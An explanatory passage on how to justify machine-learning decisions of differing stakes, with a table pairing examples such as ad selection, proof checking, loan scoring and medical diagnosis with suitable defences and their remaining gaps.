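*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes decisions, such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements. Average performance is a reasonable guide for these decisions because a single mistake does little harm. How to defend a high-stakes decision also depends on whether the inputs mean something to a person, whether anyone can check the answer, and whether the person affected is entitled to reasons.

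| Decision | Most suitable defence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an online advertisement | Average accuracy | Which cases it gets wrong |
| Accepting a mathematical proof | A machine check, and a human check of the formal statement | Why the theorem is true, if the proof is hard to follow |
| Telling a voter the registration deadline | A check against the state's official election website | Why the chatbot was wrong, if it was |
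| Scoring a loan from a table of financial records | A readable model, if it is about as accurate as the best network | Whether the factors it uses are fair |
| Diagnosing a patient from images or a consultation | Clinical trials, continued monitoring and a confirming test where one exists | Whether this patient is an exception, if there is no such test |
| Recommending a loan decision from an applicant's letters | Brief reasons, tested by changing the inputs, and a person who can overrule the model | Influences that nobody thought to test |
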